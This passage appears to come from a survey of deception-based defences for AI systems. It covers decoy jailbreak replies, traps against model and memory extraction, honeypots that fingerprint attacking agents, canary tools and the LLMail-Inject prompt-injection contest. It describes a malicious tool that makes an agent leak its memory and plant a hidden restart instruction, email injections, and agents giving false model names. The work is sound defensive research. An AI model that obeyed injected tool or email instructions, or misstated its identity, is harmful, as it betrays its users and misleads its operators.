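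The guardrail's sensitive subjects include health, law and politics. Someone who asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller needs a number, which the filter might remove. If the answer still looks complete, the person has no reason to look elsewhere. The bait question might also push an honest user to say something that looks suspicious.

The decoy replies of Zhao and colleagues could be more confusing to users. Their system sends one whenever the protected model refuses for safety reasons, even by mistake. Some replies present a meaningless string of symbols as an encoded version of the requested instructions. The researchers found no loss of usefulness, but tested this only on a benchmark of formatting and similar instructions, which a model would rarely refuse.

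Honest users may well outnumber attackers among the people who receive decoy replies, as HoneyRoute's error rates suggest.

### Whether a model should mislead its users

Honeypots have always relied on deceiving attackers, and someone trying to misuse a service has little claim to a truthful answer. Soosahabi and Namsani add that deception may discourage attackers, because they can no longer trust an apparent success. But honest users would have the same reason to distrust the service's answers.

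Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, conflicts with HoneyTrap's use of decoy answers. By default, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why. It should never deceive them in ways that could cause real harm or that they would object to. Businesses that build products on Claude cannot override these defaults. Taken literally, the rule against deception protects attackers too, since they would also object to being deceived.

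Anthropic also does not want Claude to water down an answer without saying so, which is close to what the guardrail's filter does. Under a related passage, Claude does not have to explain why it declines, but it must not present a deliberately poor answer as its best effort. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* and considers it a good rule for people too. An operator could avoid breaking these rules by having a different model write the decoy replies, but users would still be misled.

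Open refusal lets an honest user look for help elsewhere. But attackers can keep trying after a refusal, so the operator also has to limit the number of attempts. In the earlier example with a 4.5% chance per attempt, an attacker has a 21% chance of succeeding within five attempts and a 90% chance within 50. Attackers can open new accounts, but this takes time and money. None of these studies compares decoy replies with suspending a client after several detected attempts.

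The guardrail could also ask bait questions that contain nothing false, such as the one about an invented puzzle box, and say that it has left out some details. The operator would still collect evidence of intent, but an automated judge would probably recognise that statement as a partial refusal. This would remove most of the protection that decoy replies provide against automated attacks.

Deception is therefore hardest to replace when the attacker is an automated tool. An operator could deceive only clients that have already sent dozens of versions of the same forbidden request, which few honest people would do, and openly refuse forbidden requests from everyone else. Soosahabi and Namsani similarly suggest using decoy replies after a pattern of repeated malicious prompts, preferably in systems where no person reads the answers, and they accept that honest users sometimes need a clear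 refusal. HoneyTrap can start giving vague replies much earlier in a conversation, when the defender has the least evidence about who is asking.

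## Fabricated knowledge, memory and search results as decoys

A decoy reply to a jailbreak only has to fool the attacker during the conversation. Someone copying a model or a document store uses the answers later, so a defender can also plant content that identifies the copy or makes it worse. The defender can put this content in the model's answers, the retrieval store or an agent's memory.

### How attackers copy a model or a document store

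To train a copy on a model's answers, an attacker must ask the model many questions. These cost money and may attract attention, so attackers try to learn as much as possible from each one. One efficient method is to pick out the technical terms in an answer and ask next about the ones the copy has the least information about. If an answer about chest pain mentions an unfamiliar enzyme, the attacker asks about the enzyme next.

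An attacker can copy a document store in much the same way. A retrieval system turns questions and documents into embeddings and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The attacker uses those documents to choose the next question. An agent's memory of earlier sessions is also at risk, because it may hold other people's requests. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues designed MEXTRA, an attack that tries to extract these requests using only prompts, and tested it on two agents.

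*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack through a malicious tool. When the victim's agent calls the tool, the tool instructs the agent to search its memory and pass the results back in the next call. Each later reply is worded to steer the search towards parts of the memory the attacker has not seen yet. Before it finishes, the tool leaves a hidden instruction that restarts the attack in a later session.

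### Marking the copy with HoneypotNet

An early system of this kind protects image classifiers, models that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier returns a probability for each class, and an attacker can train a copy on these probabilities. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, replaced the classifier's last layer with one that passes a hidden weakness to any copy. They trained the new layer by repeating three steps 30 times:

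1. They trained a small stand-in copy on the layer's answers, as an attacker would.
2. They searched for a small square of pixels, called the trigger, that made the stand-in put any picture in one chosen class.
3. They adjusted the layer so that it reacted to the trigger but still classified ordinary pictures correctly.

The attacker never sees the trigger, but the copy learns to react to it from the probabilities alone. To test a suspect model, the owner adds the trigger to pictures from other classes and counts how many the model puts in the chosen class. In tests of five extraction methods with 30,000 queries each, copies of protected models put 52% to 93% of these pictures in the chosen class, versus at most 2% for copies of unprotected models. Such a high rate is strong evidence of copying, but the owner can measure it only if they can send pictures to the suspect model.

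HoneypotNet does little to stop the attacker from getting a useful copy. In one test, the copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 82.3%, compared with 83.0% without the defence. Every customer also receives the altered probabilities, because the researchers assume the owner cannot tell customers from attackers. When they made the trigger larger than 6 by 6 pixels, the protected model also reacted to it much more strongly, so anyone who discovered the trigger could have used it against the real service.

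### Wasting the attacker's questions

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes Knowledge Trap, a system meant to make the attacker's copy worse. When an attacker bases each question on terms from the previous answer, the defender can influence what the attacker asks next. Knowledge Trap uses this to lead the attacker toward true but useless information. For a medical model, this includes information about humoral pathology, the old theory that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes disease.

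To find such topics, Dai and Dong had a language model propose 4,230 and removed those that shared too many terms with the medical exams used for testing. They then trained a small model on questions and answers about each remaining topic, and kept the topic only if the model's exam score rose by no more than two percentage points. This left 1,500 topics. The prepared answer for each mentions three others, so a follow-up question always leads to another decoy.

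For every request, Knowledge Trap does the following:

1. It calculates a suspicion score.
2. If the request is about a decoy topic, it returns the prepared answer, whatever the score.
3. Otherwise the real model answers. If the score is above 0.6, the system adds a sentence that mentions a decoy topic the attacker has not visited, which Dai and Dong call a breadcrumb.

In one run of 200 questions, the attacker spent 90.5% of the questions after detection on decoy topics.

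### The test for attackers

The suspicion score has a fixed part and three parts that depend on the request:

score = 0.20 + 0.15 (if the question has at least eight tokens) + 0.15 (if it contains a word such as "define", "explain" or "which") + the smaller of 0.35 and 0.7 × (t + 1) ÷ B

Here t is the question's position in the session and B is the attacker's total number of questions, 500 in the main tests. A real defender would have to guess B.

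The published weights cannot produce the reported results. The score cannot exceed 0.85, but Dai and Dong report an average of 0.86 for attackers. They also report detecting the attacker at the fifth question, when the highest possible score is about 0.51. By this formula, a session would need about 70 questions to pass 0.6, even if every question were long and contained one of the words. The software may use different weights from those in the paper.

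The result for ordinary users has a similar problem. Dai and Dong ran 8,242 exam questions through the test one at a time, and it flagged none. If each question counted as the start of a session, its score could not exceed about 0.50, which is below the 0.6 needed for a flag. They also simulated 500 honest sessions of 50 questions each without a false alarm, but 50 questions are too few to reach 0.6. A student preparing for an exam might ask 100. Dai and Dong also report no false alarms for such students, although the formula would flag the later questions if they were long and asked for explanations.

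### How much worse the copy becomes

The main measure is agreement, the share of exam questions on which the copy gives the same answer as the original. The original was GPT-4.1 and the copy was Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 500 answers. Knowledge Trap lowered average agreement across five medical, financial and legal tests from 44.0% to 37.8%. On one medical exam, the copy's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 50.1%, while GPT-4.1 scored 78.0%.

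This is a modest loss, but an attacker would need more than twice as many questions to make a copy of the same quality. With the defence, a copy made using 1,000 medical questions agreed with the original 57.2% of the time. Without it, 500 questions were enough for 62.3% agreement. The defence's advantage began to shrink at 2,000 questions because the attacker had used up some of the decoy topics.

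In one control, Dai and Dong turned off the breadcrumbs and kept only the detection. Agreement on the medical exam still fell by 3.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the full system. This drop is hard to explain because detection alone does not change any answer, so part of the full system's effect may have a cause other than the breadcrumbs.

The effect also depends heavily on how the attacker chooses questions:

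| How the attacker works | Change in agreement on the medical exam (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Follows up terms in the answers | −7.8 |
| Picks from a fixed pool the questions the copy is least sure about | −4.4 |
| Uses a list of questions written in advance | −2.7 |
| Writes questions about whatever the copy does badly | −2.6 |
| Imitates ordinary exam questions | −0.9 (± 1.1) |
| Follows up terms but spreads 500 questions over 20 sessions | −1.1 (± 1.4) |

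The last two results are too small to distinguish from no effect. Splitting the questions between sessions takes little skill. An operator could counter it by adding up suspicion across each account's sessions, but honest customers who use the service every day could then accumulate suspicion too.

Dai and Dong also tested HoneypotNet, which lowered average agreement by only 1.6 points. The comparison is unfair because HoneypotNet was designed to mark copies of image classifiers without changing their accuracy.

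### Decoy records in an agent's memory

*MemPot* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, ICML 2026 poster) places decoys among the real records that an agent can retrieve. It needs a sample of earlier attacks, and it creates and uses the decoys in three stages.

First, it determines where the decoys' embeddings should be. The researchers trained a program to imitate attackers' questions and had a language model write questions that honest users might ask. They then moved the decoys to positions where the attackers' questions, but not the honest ones, would land nearby.

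Second, it writes a text for each position, choosing words that bring the text's embedding close to the planned one. The text also has to be readable, follow from a safe summary of the topic and differ from the real records.

Third, it counts how many decoys and how many real records each question retrieves. It divides the first number by the second, after adding a small constant to both to avoid dividing by zero, and multiplies the results from successive questions. This is an approximate version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The system blocks the session when the product reaches

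(1 − β) ÷ α

where α is the intended share of honest sessions blocked by mistake and β is the intended share of attackers missed. Wang, Zhai and colleagues set both to 10%, which gives a limit of 9. Suppose a question retrieves three decoys and one real record. Ignoring the small constant, the ratio is 3, so two such questions are enough to block the session. A question that retrieves one decoy and three real records has a ratio of 1/3 and cancels out one of the suspicious questions. An attacker could therefore mix in ordinary questions to stay below the limit.

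Decoys made up 2% of the records in two large document stores and 4% in two small agent memories. The researchers then ran attacks of 64 questions. The table shows some of the results, including those for IKEA, an attack that uses natural-looking questions.

| Attack and target | Caught when 1% of honest users are flagged | Caught when 10% are flagged | Average questions before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
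| RAG-Thief, medical documents | 96% | 99% | 9 |
| IKEA, medical documents | 42% | 91% | 9 |
| IKEA, Pokémon documents | 67% | 98% | 7 |
| MEXTRA (general version), health-record agent | 81% | 96% | 7 |
| IKEA, health-record agent | 98% | 100% | 2 |

ControlNet, a detector that compares each question with normal ones and uses no decoys, caught every RAG-Thief attack. But it caught none of the IKEA attacks on the medical documents at the 1% setting, so MemPot is most useful against attackers who try to make their questions look normal.

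False alarms also matter most with these attackers. If 1% of the sessions on the medical store were IKEA attacks, about 30% of the flagged sessions would be attacks at the 1% false-alarm setting, and about 8% at the 10% setting. By the ninth question, the attacker could also have received up to 36 records, some of them real.

Wang, Zhai and colleagues prove that with ideal decoys and exact probabilities, their test needs no more questions on average than any test without decoys. The working system only estimates the probabilities, and in one of 14 comparisons it was slower than the best detector without decoys, needing nine questions instead of four to detect RAG-Thief on the medical documents. The proof also doesn't cover unfamiliar attacks. The researchers built the imitation attacker from 256 samples of each attack, so the decoys were tuned to attract the attacks used in the evaluation.

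The decoys had little measured effect on honest users. A shopping agent completed 43.8% of its tasks with decoys and 44.6% without them, and accuracy on Pokémon questions stayed at 98%. Counting decoys adds no noticeable delay, since the agent must search its memory anyway.

MemPot assumes that the attacker is the person asking the questions. *Isolated but Exposed* describes an attack in which the searches come from an honest user's own agent, so blocking the session would punish the victim. A decoy record would still be useful as a canary. If it appeared in a call to an outside tool, the operator would know that the tool was collecting memories and could disconnect it.

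### Synthetic documents and canaries

A quarantine model is not allowed to access real records, so its retrieval store must contain only invented documents. Defenders can adapt MemPot's method of writing decoys to produce them. The defender lists the kinds of document an attacker would expect, writes a safe summary of each topic and has a language model write documents from the summaries. Software then compares these documents with the real store and rejects any that are too similar. The documents must also agree with each other, because an attacker who looked up the same invented employee twice would notice if the job titles differed.

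A canary in a store that mixes real and invented documents signals possible copying as soon as a search returns it. If the whole store is invented, every search returns a decoy, so a canary provides new evidence only if its contents later appear somewhere else.

For example, the defender could give an invented product a code with six random digits. A competitor's model that wasn't trained on the copied text would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. If the defender used a different code for each diverted session, the code could also identify which session the text came from. A model that fails to supply the code may still have been trained on the text, because models often fail to learn details that appear only once in their training data.

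### Why the number of decoys is not enough

Suppose a store has 10,000 documents, 100 of which are decoys, and each query returns five documents at random. Each returned document has a 99% chance of being real. The chance that N queries return at least one decoy is therefore:

1 − 0.99^(5 × N)

For 46 queries, the chance of retrieving at least one decoy is 1 − 0.99^230, or about 90%. By then, the attacker would have received about 228 real documents, counting repeats. If retrieval were random, an honest user who asked 46 questions would have the same chance, so retrieving a decoy would show only that somebody had asked a lot of questions.

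Real retrieval depends on similarity, so decoys can be much less or much more effective than this calculation suggests. Someone who asks 46 questions about one product may receive the same five documents every time and never see a decoy about anything else. An attacker who steers each search towards unexplored documents, as in *Isolated but Exposed*, covers far more of the store and should retrieve decoys sooner, unless they are all clustered in one part of it.

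MemPot depends on this difference. If 2% of the documents are decoys and a query returns four documents at random, the chance that at least three are decoys is about 3 in 100,000. The system can therefore detect attackers within a few questions only if their questions retrieve decoys far more often than chance. A defender should judge a set of decoys by how often attackers and honest users retrieve them, which requires testing questions from both groups on the actual store.

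### Decoys that reach honest users

A planted record can mislead the system's legitimate users. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes attackers who plant a false record in an agent's memory so that the agent later confuses one patient with another. A defender's decoy could cause a similar mistake if the agent retrieved it for a doctor and treated it as real.

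MemPot reduces this risk by requiring each decoy to follow from a safe summary. A stricter solution would count the decoys in the search results and remove them before the model reads the results. Detection would work as before and honest users would never see a decoy, but the attacker would also receive no false content or canaries.

Knowledge Trap's prepared answers are supposed to be factually correct, but its breadcrumbs may be false. Examples include statements that the subject of an answer "shares similarities with" a decoy topic, or that practitioners have noticed a connection. The system picks the unvisited topic with the most links to others, without checking whether it is related to the answer. Every topic has exactly three links, so this rule does not narrow the choice. If the system flagged a medical student by mistake, it could tell them that a modern treatment resembles an ancient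 theory.

HoneyRoute's fake credentials also reached honest users, and a stricter threshold would only partly solve this. Jin found that raising the threshold score for bait from 0.7 to 0.8 would reduce the share of harmless requests above the threshold from 22.3% to 6.7%, but would also reduce the share of attack prompts above it from 88% to 65%.

### False content that spreads

The people who use a stolen copy may not know it was stolen. HoneypotNet lets a model's owner deliberately make a copy misclassify pictures, which Wang, Gu and colleagues present as a deterrent. If a clinic bought the copy from the thief, its patients would suffer from the errors. Even Knowledge Trap, which adds no deliberate errors, produced a copy that answered more medical questions incorrectly.

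Invented documents can spread more easily than a model. An attacker might publish them as a leak, after which search engines could index them and other companies could train models on them. The defender would find it hard to correct every copy. True but obsolete content is less harmful than invented facts if it spreads. If a decoy must contain something false, the defender can limit the harm by also inventing the people and companies in it, and by leaving out medical doses, legal advice and anything else a stranger might act on. A list of all the invented facts would let the defender confirm later that a leaked document was a decoy.

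### Synthetic records that reveal real ones

The easiest way to make convincing decoys is to have a language model rewrite real records or to train it on them, but both methods can leak the real data that the decoys are meant to protect. A model trained on the records can memorise unusual passages and repeat them. A rewritten record can also identify someone without repeating the original wording. Suppose a clinic's real record describes a 47-year-old dentist from a small village who has a rare disease. A decoy with a new name and different sentences would still identify the patient if it kept the age, job, village and disease.

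MemPot lowers a decoy's score according to its similarity to the closest real record. This discourages near-copies but doesn't guarantee privacy, because MemPot also scores readability, accuracy and closeness to the planned position, and a text that does well on those can win even if it resembles a real record. A fixed limit on similarity would prevent this. Neither the penalty nor a limit would reliably catch a decoy that repeats a few identifying details about a real person, because embeddings measure the overall meaning of a text and those details may hardly change it. The main results in the MemPot paper cover detection and usefulness, not how much an attacker could learn about real people from the decoys.

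Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee for a generator trained on real records: adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where the defender chooses ε. This factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1, which hides an individual fairly well, but about 22,000 when ε = 10, which guarantees very little. A smaller ε requires more random noise during training, which tends to remove the unusual details that make a record look real.

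A decoy store rarely needs this much realism. The defender can write the topic summaries by hand and give the language model no real records, so it has no patient's details to repeat. The choice of topics may still reveal something, since a store full of invented HIV records suggests that the clinic treats people with HIV. Adding decoys about conditions the clinic does not treat would make this inference less reliable.

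## Shibboleth and fake tool servers that identify attacking agents

A canary can show that someone copied a document, but not what software did the copying. Since 2024, researchers have built decoys to find out whether a visitor is an AI agent and, more recently, which model and harness it uses. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and runs it as an agent.

### Hidden instructions on Palisade's servers

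In late 2024, the research group Palisade put decoy servers on the internet to look for AI agents among ordinary attackers. The servers ran a modified version of Cowrie, a program that imitates a machine people can log in to remotely (Reworr and Volkov, 2024, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). Palisade ran it on ten addresses in several countries and gave some servers domain names that suggested government or defence work.

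Reworr and Volkov hid instructions in the welcome message, in the output of common commands and in files. One instruction mentioned a secret command whose password was the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack script cannot follow such instructions, but a person could, so they also measured how quickly each visitor responded. In their laboratory, agents based on GPT-4o typically took less than 1.7 seconds, too little time for a person to read the text and type an answer. Most scripts were just as fast, so the method needs both tests.

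The servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months and found eight possible AI agents. In a post about the project, Palisade Research counts only one as confirmed, because the other seven followed a hidden instruction but failed the timing test. One of the slow visitors often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person.

These results don't show how many agents attacked the servers. An agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have looked like a script, and Palisade had not yet measured how many agents its method missed.

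That problem has grown as developers have trained models to resist instructions in the text they read. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had five recent models attack a server containing a published prompt injection that asked for the model's name. In 30 runs, no agent gave its real name. The agents responded 27 times with empty messages or invented names, from which Palisade would still have known that they were agents. But in all 21 runs that the researchers analysed for suspicion, the agent recognised the injection, and in 12 of them it also called the server a honeypot or trap. An injection written specially for these models might work better.

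### Making the agent supply the evidence

Shibboleth, which Pasquini and colleagues published in November 2026, requires an agent to provide information in exchange for something it is trying to obtain, and uses no hidden instructions. A decoy that an agent uses as its model can read the agent's instructions directly, but a decoy under attack receives only the agent's requests and commands. Shibboleth is designed to make those requests more informative. The name comes from a biblical story in which people revealed their origin by how they pronounced a word.

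*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) shows why the bait has to be something the agent needs. In one experiment, the server leaked a real key, so the agent ignored a fake backup file and a fake internal service and used the key to steal the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a canary key. A different, smaller model used the canary in 19 of 20 sessions and stole nothing. Closing the leak without adding a canary also stopped every theft, so the canary helped detect and block the agent but did not make the records any safer.

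Shibboleth's main example is a fake MCP server that claims to hold the passwords and keys for updating software at electricity substations. To get these fake credentials, the agent has to complete three steps:

1. It names its model. MCP has an optional feature that lets a server ask the client's model to write something. The fake server makes this feature compulsory and refuses to open a session until the client says which model it will use.
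2. It writes an entry for the operators' log, a risk assessment and a note on how to reverse the change. Each text must be at least 80 characters long, and the agent cannot submit the same one twice.
3. It collects the credentials, which the server releases after accepting the last text.

Companies often require such records before a software change, so the requests look routine. The five models that never gave their names in response to the injection gave them in 14 of 15 runs with this server. In the runs that the researchers analysed for suspicion, no agent treated the request for its name as hostile during the attack.

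### Declared names and writing style

Shibboleth uses an agent's declared name first and the agent's writing only if there is no valid name. The declared name needs checking because agents often give false names, even when nobody has told them to. Across three traps, 32% of runs included at least one false name, usually that of a retired model. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models before its own. In another, Grok 4.6 gave 41 different names in 123 attempts to connect.

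Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model in 89% of runs by taking the first valid name the agent gave. They count a name as valid if it has the right format and is not on their list of placeholders and retired models. Taking the first name, valid or not, would have identified the right model in 76% of runs. The server must not give an example of a valid name, because agents copy it.

To identify a model from its writing, Shibboleth counts fragments of two to five characters in the agent's texts and gives more weight to unusual ones. It compares the result with a stored profile of each known model and chooses the closest. Adding a new model takes only a few recorded attacks.

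The researchers tested 15 models with three harnesses, plus a fourth for Claude Opus 5, and gave each agent one of seven tasks, such as collecting passwords or gaining access unnoticed. The table shows how often they identified the model correctly. Agents contact the change desk, a fake service for approving changes, through A2A, a protocol for communication between agents.

| Trap | Declared name only | Writing only | Name first, then writing |
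|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Change desk | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| Remote login server | 84% | No texts collected | Not applicable |

A random guess would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing is clearly informative. But most of the combined method's accuracy comes from the declared names, and the writing adds only two or three percentage points. The combined method was still right 90% to 92% of the time when the classifier had never seen the harness or the type of task.

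### How to measure what a gate reveals

Pasquini and colleagues call each point where the agent has to provide something a gate. They define a gate's discriminative power by comparing the answers of different configurations, meaning combinations of a model and a harness. For any two configurations, the total variation distance is:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two configurations give answer x, and the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose a gate lets agents submit a report as a table or as plain text. One agent chooses a table 80% of the time and plain text 20% of the time, while another chooses them 30% and 70% of the time. The distance is:

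½ × (|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5

The distance between two agents ranges from 0, when they answer in the same way, to 1, when they never give the same answer. The gate's discriminative power is the average distance over all pairs of different configurations.

If the two agents in the example are equally common, a defender who sees one report can identify the right agent 75% of the time. Going by the majority of three independent reports raises this to 84%. Asking for several texts helps, although texts from one session are not fully independent.

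The average distance can be high even when the gate cannot distinguish some agents at all. For example, if two of three agents always answer identically and the third never gives the same answer as either, the pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67.

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly for free text, because the probability of every possible text is unknown. The researchers instead had Claude Opus 5 design traps, then ran simulated attacks on them. A judge model tried to sort the recorded traces by the model that produced them. The researchers then asked the attacking agents whether they had suspected a honeypot, and another agent used this feedback and the judge's results to revise the traps. The simulations used five of the 15 models in the final test, so the traps may work less well on unfamiliar models.

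### Identifying the harness

Harnesses have less influence on what an agent writes, so Shibboleth has a separate trap that tests how they handle technical details. It imitates a system for updating a group of machines, and its log leaks three fake credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide parts of a credential before the model can read it. Hermes Agent does this to two of the three, OpenClaw to a different pair, and OpenCode and Claude Code to none, so every agent can read at least one complete credential. The credential an agent tries to use, whether complete or shortened, helps identify the harness.

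The trap also delays its answer to one request by 150 seconds to see when the harness gives up or lets the model continue with other work. When an agent makes several requests in one step, the trap checks whether they arrive together or one after another.

The researchers wrote the rules for interpreting these signs before the test, and the rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the rules relied on strict evidence, which was never wrong. The other correct results relied on weaker evidence that the model could have produced itself, for instance by setting its own time limit. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran on Claude Code, so the result for that harness may partly reflect the model.

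### Agents told to hide their identity

In another test, the researchers told six models never to reveal their identity and to give a particular false name if asked. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. Because Shibboleth accepts any valid name before analyzing the writing, the combined method's accuracy fell from 100% to 8%. Analyzing the writing alone still identified the right model 77% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction. These figures are higher than in the main test partly because the classifier had already seen every model, harness and task.

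Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting a declared name only if Shibboleth has a writing profile for that model. This raised the combined accuracy to 79%, but all three false names in the test belonged to models without a profile. An attacker who falsely named a model with a profile would pass this check. The defender could also compare the declared name with the model the classifier picks from the writing, but the classifier is wrong in about half of ordinary runs, so many honest declarations would fail the comparison.

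The suggested check also removes the main advantage of declared names, which is that they can reveal a model nobody has profiled. In a small live deployment, one visitor declared itself to be DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the tests. With the check in place, Shibboleth would have ignored this name and chosen the closest of its 15 known models. The researchers could not confirm that the declaration was true.

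All the accuracy figures come from attacks the researchers ran in a laboratory. These attacks used few of the most capable commercial models, which mostly refuse such tasks. Real attackers may also use several models at once or step in themselves. Even a correct result identifies only the software, which many unrelated people may use, so it is weak evidence that two attacks came from the same person. It can still help a defender track how the use of a model changes over time.

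### Keeping invented results consistent

Shibboleth's MCP server offers only a few actions, so ordinary code can keep its replies consistent. *InferD*'s fake MCP server is also simple. It stores each session's tool calls and their arguments but never runs the tools. A decoy that lets an agent explore files and databases has to keep track of what it has already shown. If a language model generates each reply separately, a file may contain one password when the agent first opens it and a different one 20 commands later.

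*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by separating the invention of new content from the record of what already exists. Its decoy keeps a ledger of every file, account and other fact that the agent has seen or changed, and a graph of what the agent could plausibly find next. For example, opening a settings file may reveal a database address, but not an unrelated way to take over the machine.

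When the agent asks for something new, a small language model proposes a reply and a list of the facts needed to support it. Ordinary software then checks that the reply suits the command, agrees with the ledger and contains no real secrets. If the reply passes, the software adds the new facts to the ledger; otherwise, the agent gets an error message that introduces no new facts. The software answers later requests for the same file from the ledger, without using the model, and a file the agent deletes stays deleted.

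The researchers trained the small model on 24,807 decisions from simulated attacks. For each request, a larger model proposed three replies, and they kept the one that made a simulated attacker most likely to continue exploring the decoy.

Researchers tested AgentSnare with four attacker models on 15 web applications with real flaws. Without a defence, the attackers succeeded in at least one of three attempts for 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application. With AgentSnare, they succeeded for none. They sent 49.9% of their tool calls to the decoy, and 89.5% of their reports of success relied on evidence from the decoy. Thirteen fixed lures, such as false claims about software versions, prevented no exploits.

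AgentSnare only distracted the attackers and left the real flaws open. The attackers had 200 tool calls per attempt and still sent some of them to the real application, so an attacker with more time might have succeeded.

The evidence that consistency matters comes from a smaller test with one attacker model. Without a defence, the attacker exploited six of the 15 applications. When GPT-6 Luna wrote the decoy's replies one at a time, it exploited four. Adding the ledger and the software that checks replies reduced this to one, which is a useful improvement but a difference of only three applications.

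*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) keeps replies consistent by basing them on the real application. The decoy is a set of web addresses that ordinary users have no reason to visit. When an agent requests one, a language model writes a reply using the agent's earlier requests and the current state of the application. The decoy reveals little at first, then gives stronger hints of a flaw if the agent keeps probing.

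AgentTrap only reduced successful attacks on the real application from 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) to 38 (79.2%). Each combination of agent and model had only three runs, and five of the eight prevented attacks involved the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, running in two different agents. The researchers did not test how much the link to the real application contributed to the reduction. The results are not directly comparable with AgentSnare's because the applications and agents were different.

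AgentTrap also tries to make the agent send the key it uses for its model provider, which worked in nine runs. That key could belong to a hired tester or to someone whose account the attacker had stolen. A defender who only wants to study attacks does not need the key, and collecting it raises the same legal concerns as running code on a visitor's machine.

### What a call to a canary tool proves

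A canary tool is a fake tool that a defender gives to a working agent. The agent's normal tasks never require it, so a call to it may mean that an attacker has taken control through prompt injection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector with five default tool names, which suggest functions such as an administrator's shell or a dump of system keys. Munirathinam claims that any call to these tools confirms an injection with "one hundred percent precision", because no harmless request would lead to one.

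The evidence does not support this claim. Munirathinam ran 20 software tests, which can show that the detector registers a call but not why an agent made it. The detector also has a mode that reacts to any mention of a tool's name in a text, so a developer who asked what the tool does would set it off.

Agents also call the wrong tools when no attacker is involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many widely used models choose tools with more power than a task requires. A follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), notes earlier evidence that this happens more often after another tool fails, so an agent that cannot open a file might try a tool that appears to offer administrator access. In the follow-up's tests of eight models in 544 scenarios, describing each tool's privilege level reduced such choices by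 up to 19.3 percentage points but did not eliminate them.

Leaving the canary off the agent's list of tools would not fully solve this, because the agent could still guess the canary's name, especially if it resembles that of a common administrative tool. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes calls to nonexistent tools as one of the most commonly reported failures in live systems. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) includes tests for both inventing a missing tool and using an irrelevant one.

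Ghifiardi observed a similar mistake with a canary key. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose to use the canary it found instead, and lost its access. This happened in one small laboratory run, and another legitimate agent saw the canary without using it.

As with HoneyRoute's false alarms, even rare mistaken calls to the canary matter because most sessions contain no attack. If mistaken calls were as common as calls caused by injections, half of the alarms would be false.

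The absence of a call also proves little. An injected instruction to forward private emails requires only the email tool, so the canary would not detect it. Attackers can also tell agents to avoid the default names, which are public.

A call to a canary tool is still a good reason to investigate. The defender can search the session for outside text containing instructions to use the tool. If there is none, the agent may have made a mistake, or its user may have asked for administrator access directly. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as blocking the client for 15 minutes.

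Before relying on a canary tool, an operator can give the agent several hundred harmless tasks, including some in which the usual tool fails, and count how often it calls the canary. If 300 such tasks produced no calls, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

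## Public attack contests run on simulated deployments

Decoys work only while visitors do not know what they are, but the organisers of a public attack contest announce that the target is staged and offer prizes for breaking it. Participants agree in advance to let the organisers record their attacks. The target is an isolated deployment with simulated tools and invented data, so a successful attack harms nobody, and no one's work is logged by accident, as the developer's was in the SANS case. NIST, whose AI centre CAISI helped with one contest, calls such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

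### Emails to a simulated assistant

Microsoft organised the contest LLMail-Inject with researchers from ETH Zurich and ISTA, an Austrian research institute. It ran in two phases, from December 2024 to February 2025 and from March to April 2025. Participants played an attacker who could email the user of an AI assistant. They had to make the assistant send a message with specified content to a specified address, which the user had not asked it to do.

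*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes four scenarios. In the first two, the user asks for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always include the attacker's. In the other two, the user asks about a project or a budget, and a retrieval program picks the ten most relevant emails from a database, so the attacker's email has to look relevant to the question. For an attack to succeed in the budget scenario, the assistant must also copy a profit forecast from another email into its message, so the attack steals data.

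The organisers combined the scenarios with two models, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, and five defences, which gave 40 versions of the task:

- Spotlighting marks the text of the emails, for instance by replacing the spaces, and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.
- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier, looks for injections in the text alone.
- An LLM judge is a language model with instructions to flag injections.
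- TaskTracker compares the model's internal signals before and after it reads the emails, to see whether it has drifted from the user's task.
- The fifth defence combines the other four.

An attack succeeded only if the assistant received the email, no detector flagged it, and the assistant called its sending tool with the right address and content. Participants never saw the assistant's reply, but the website showed them which of these conditions each attempt had met. Attackers seldom get this much feedback, and those who targeted Wiz's decoys had to rely on callbacks.

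The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. Of the 370,724 submissions in the first phase, about 3,000 (less than 1%) met every condition. One successful email from the contest was a chatty note from a supposed colleague who was in trouble with the boss and offered pizza and beer in return for a favour.

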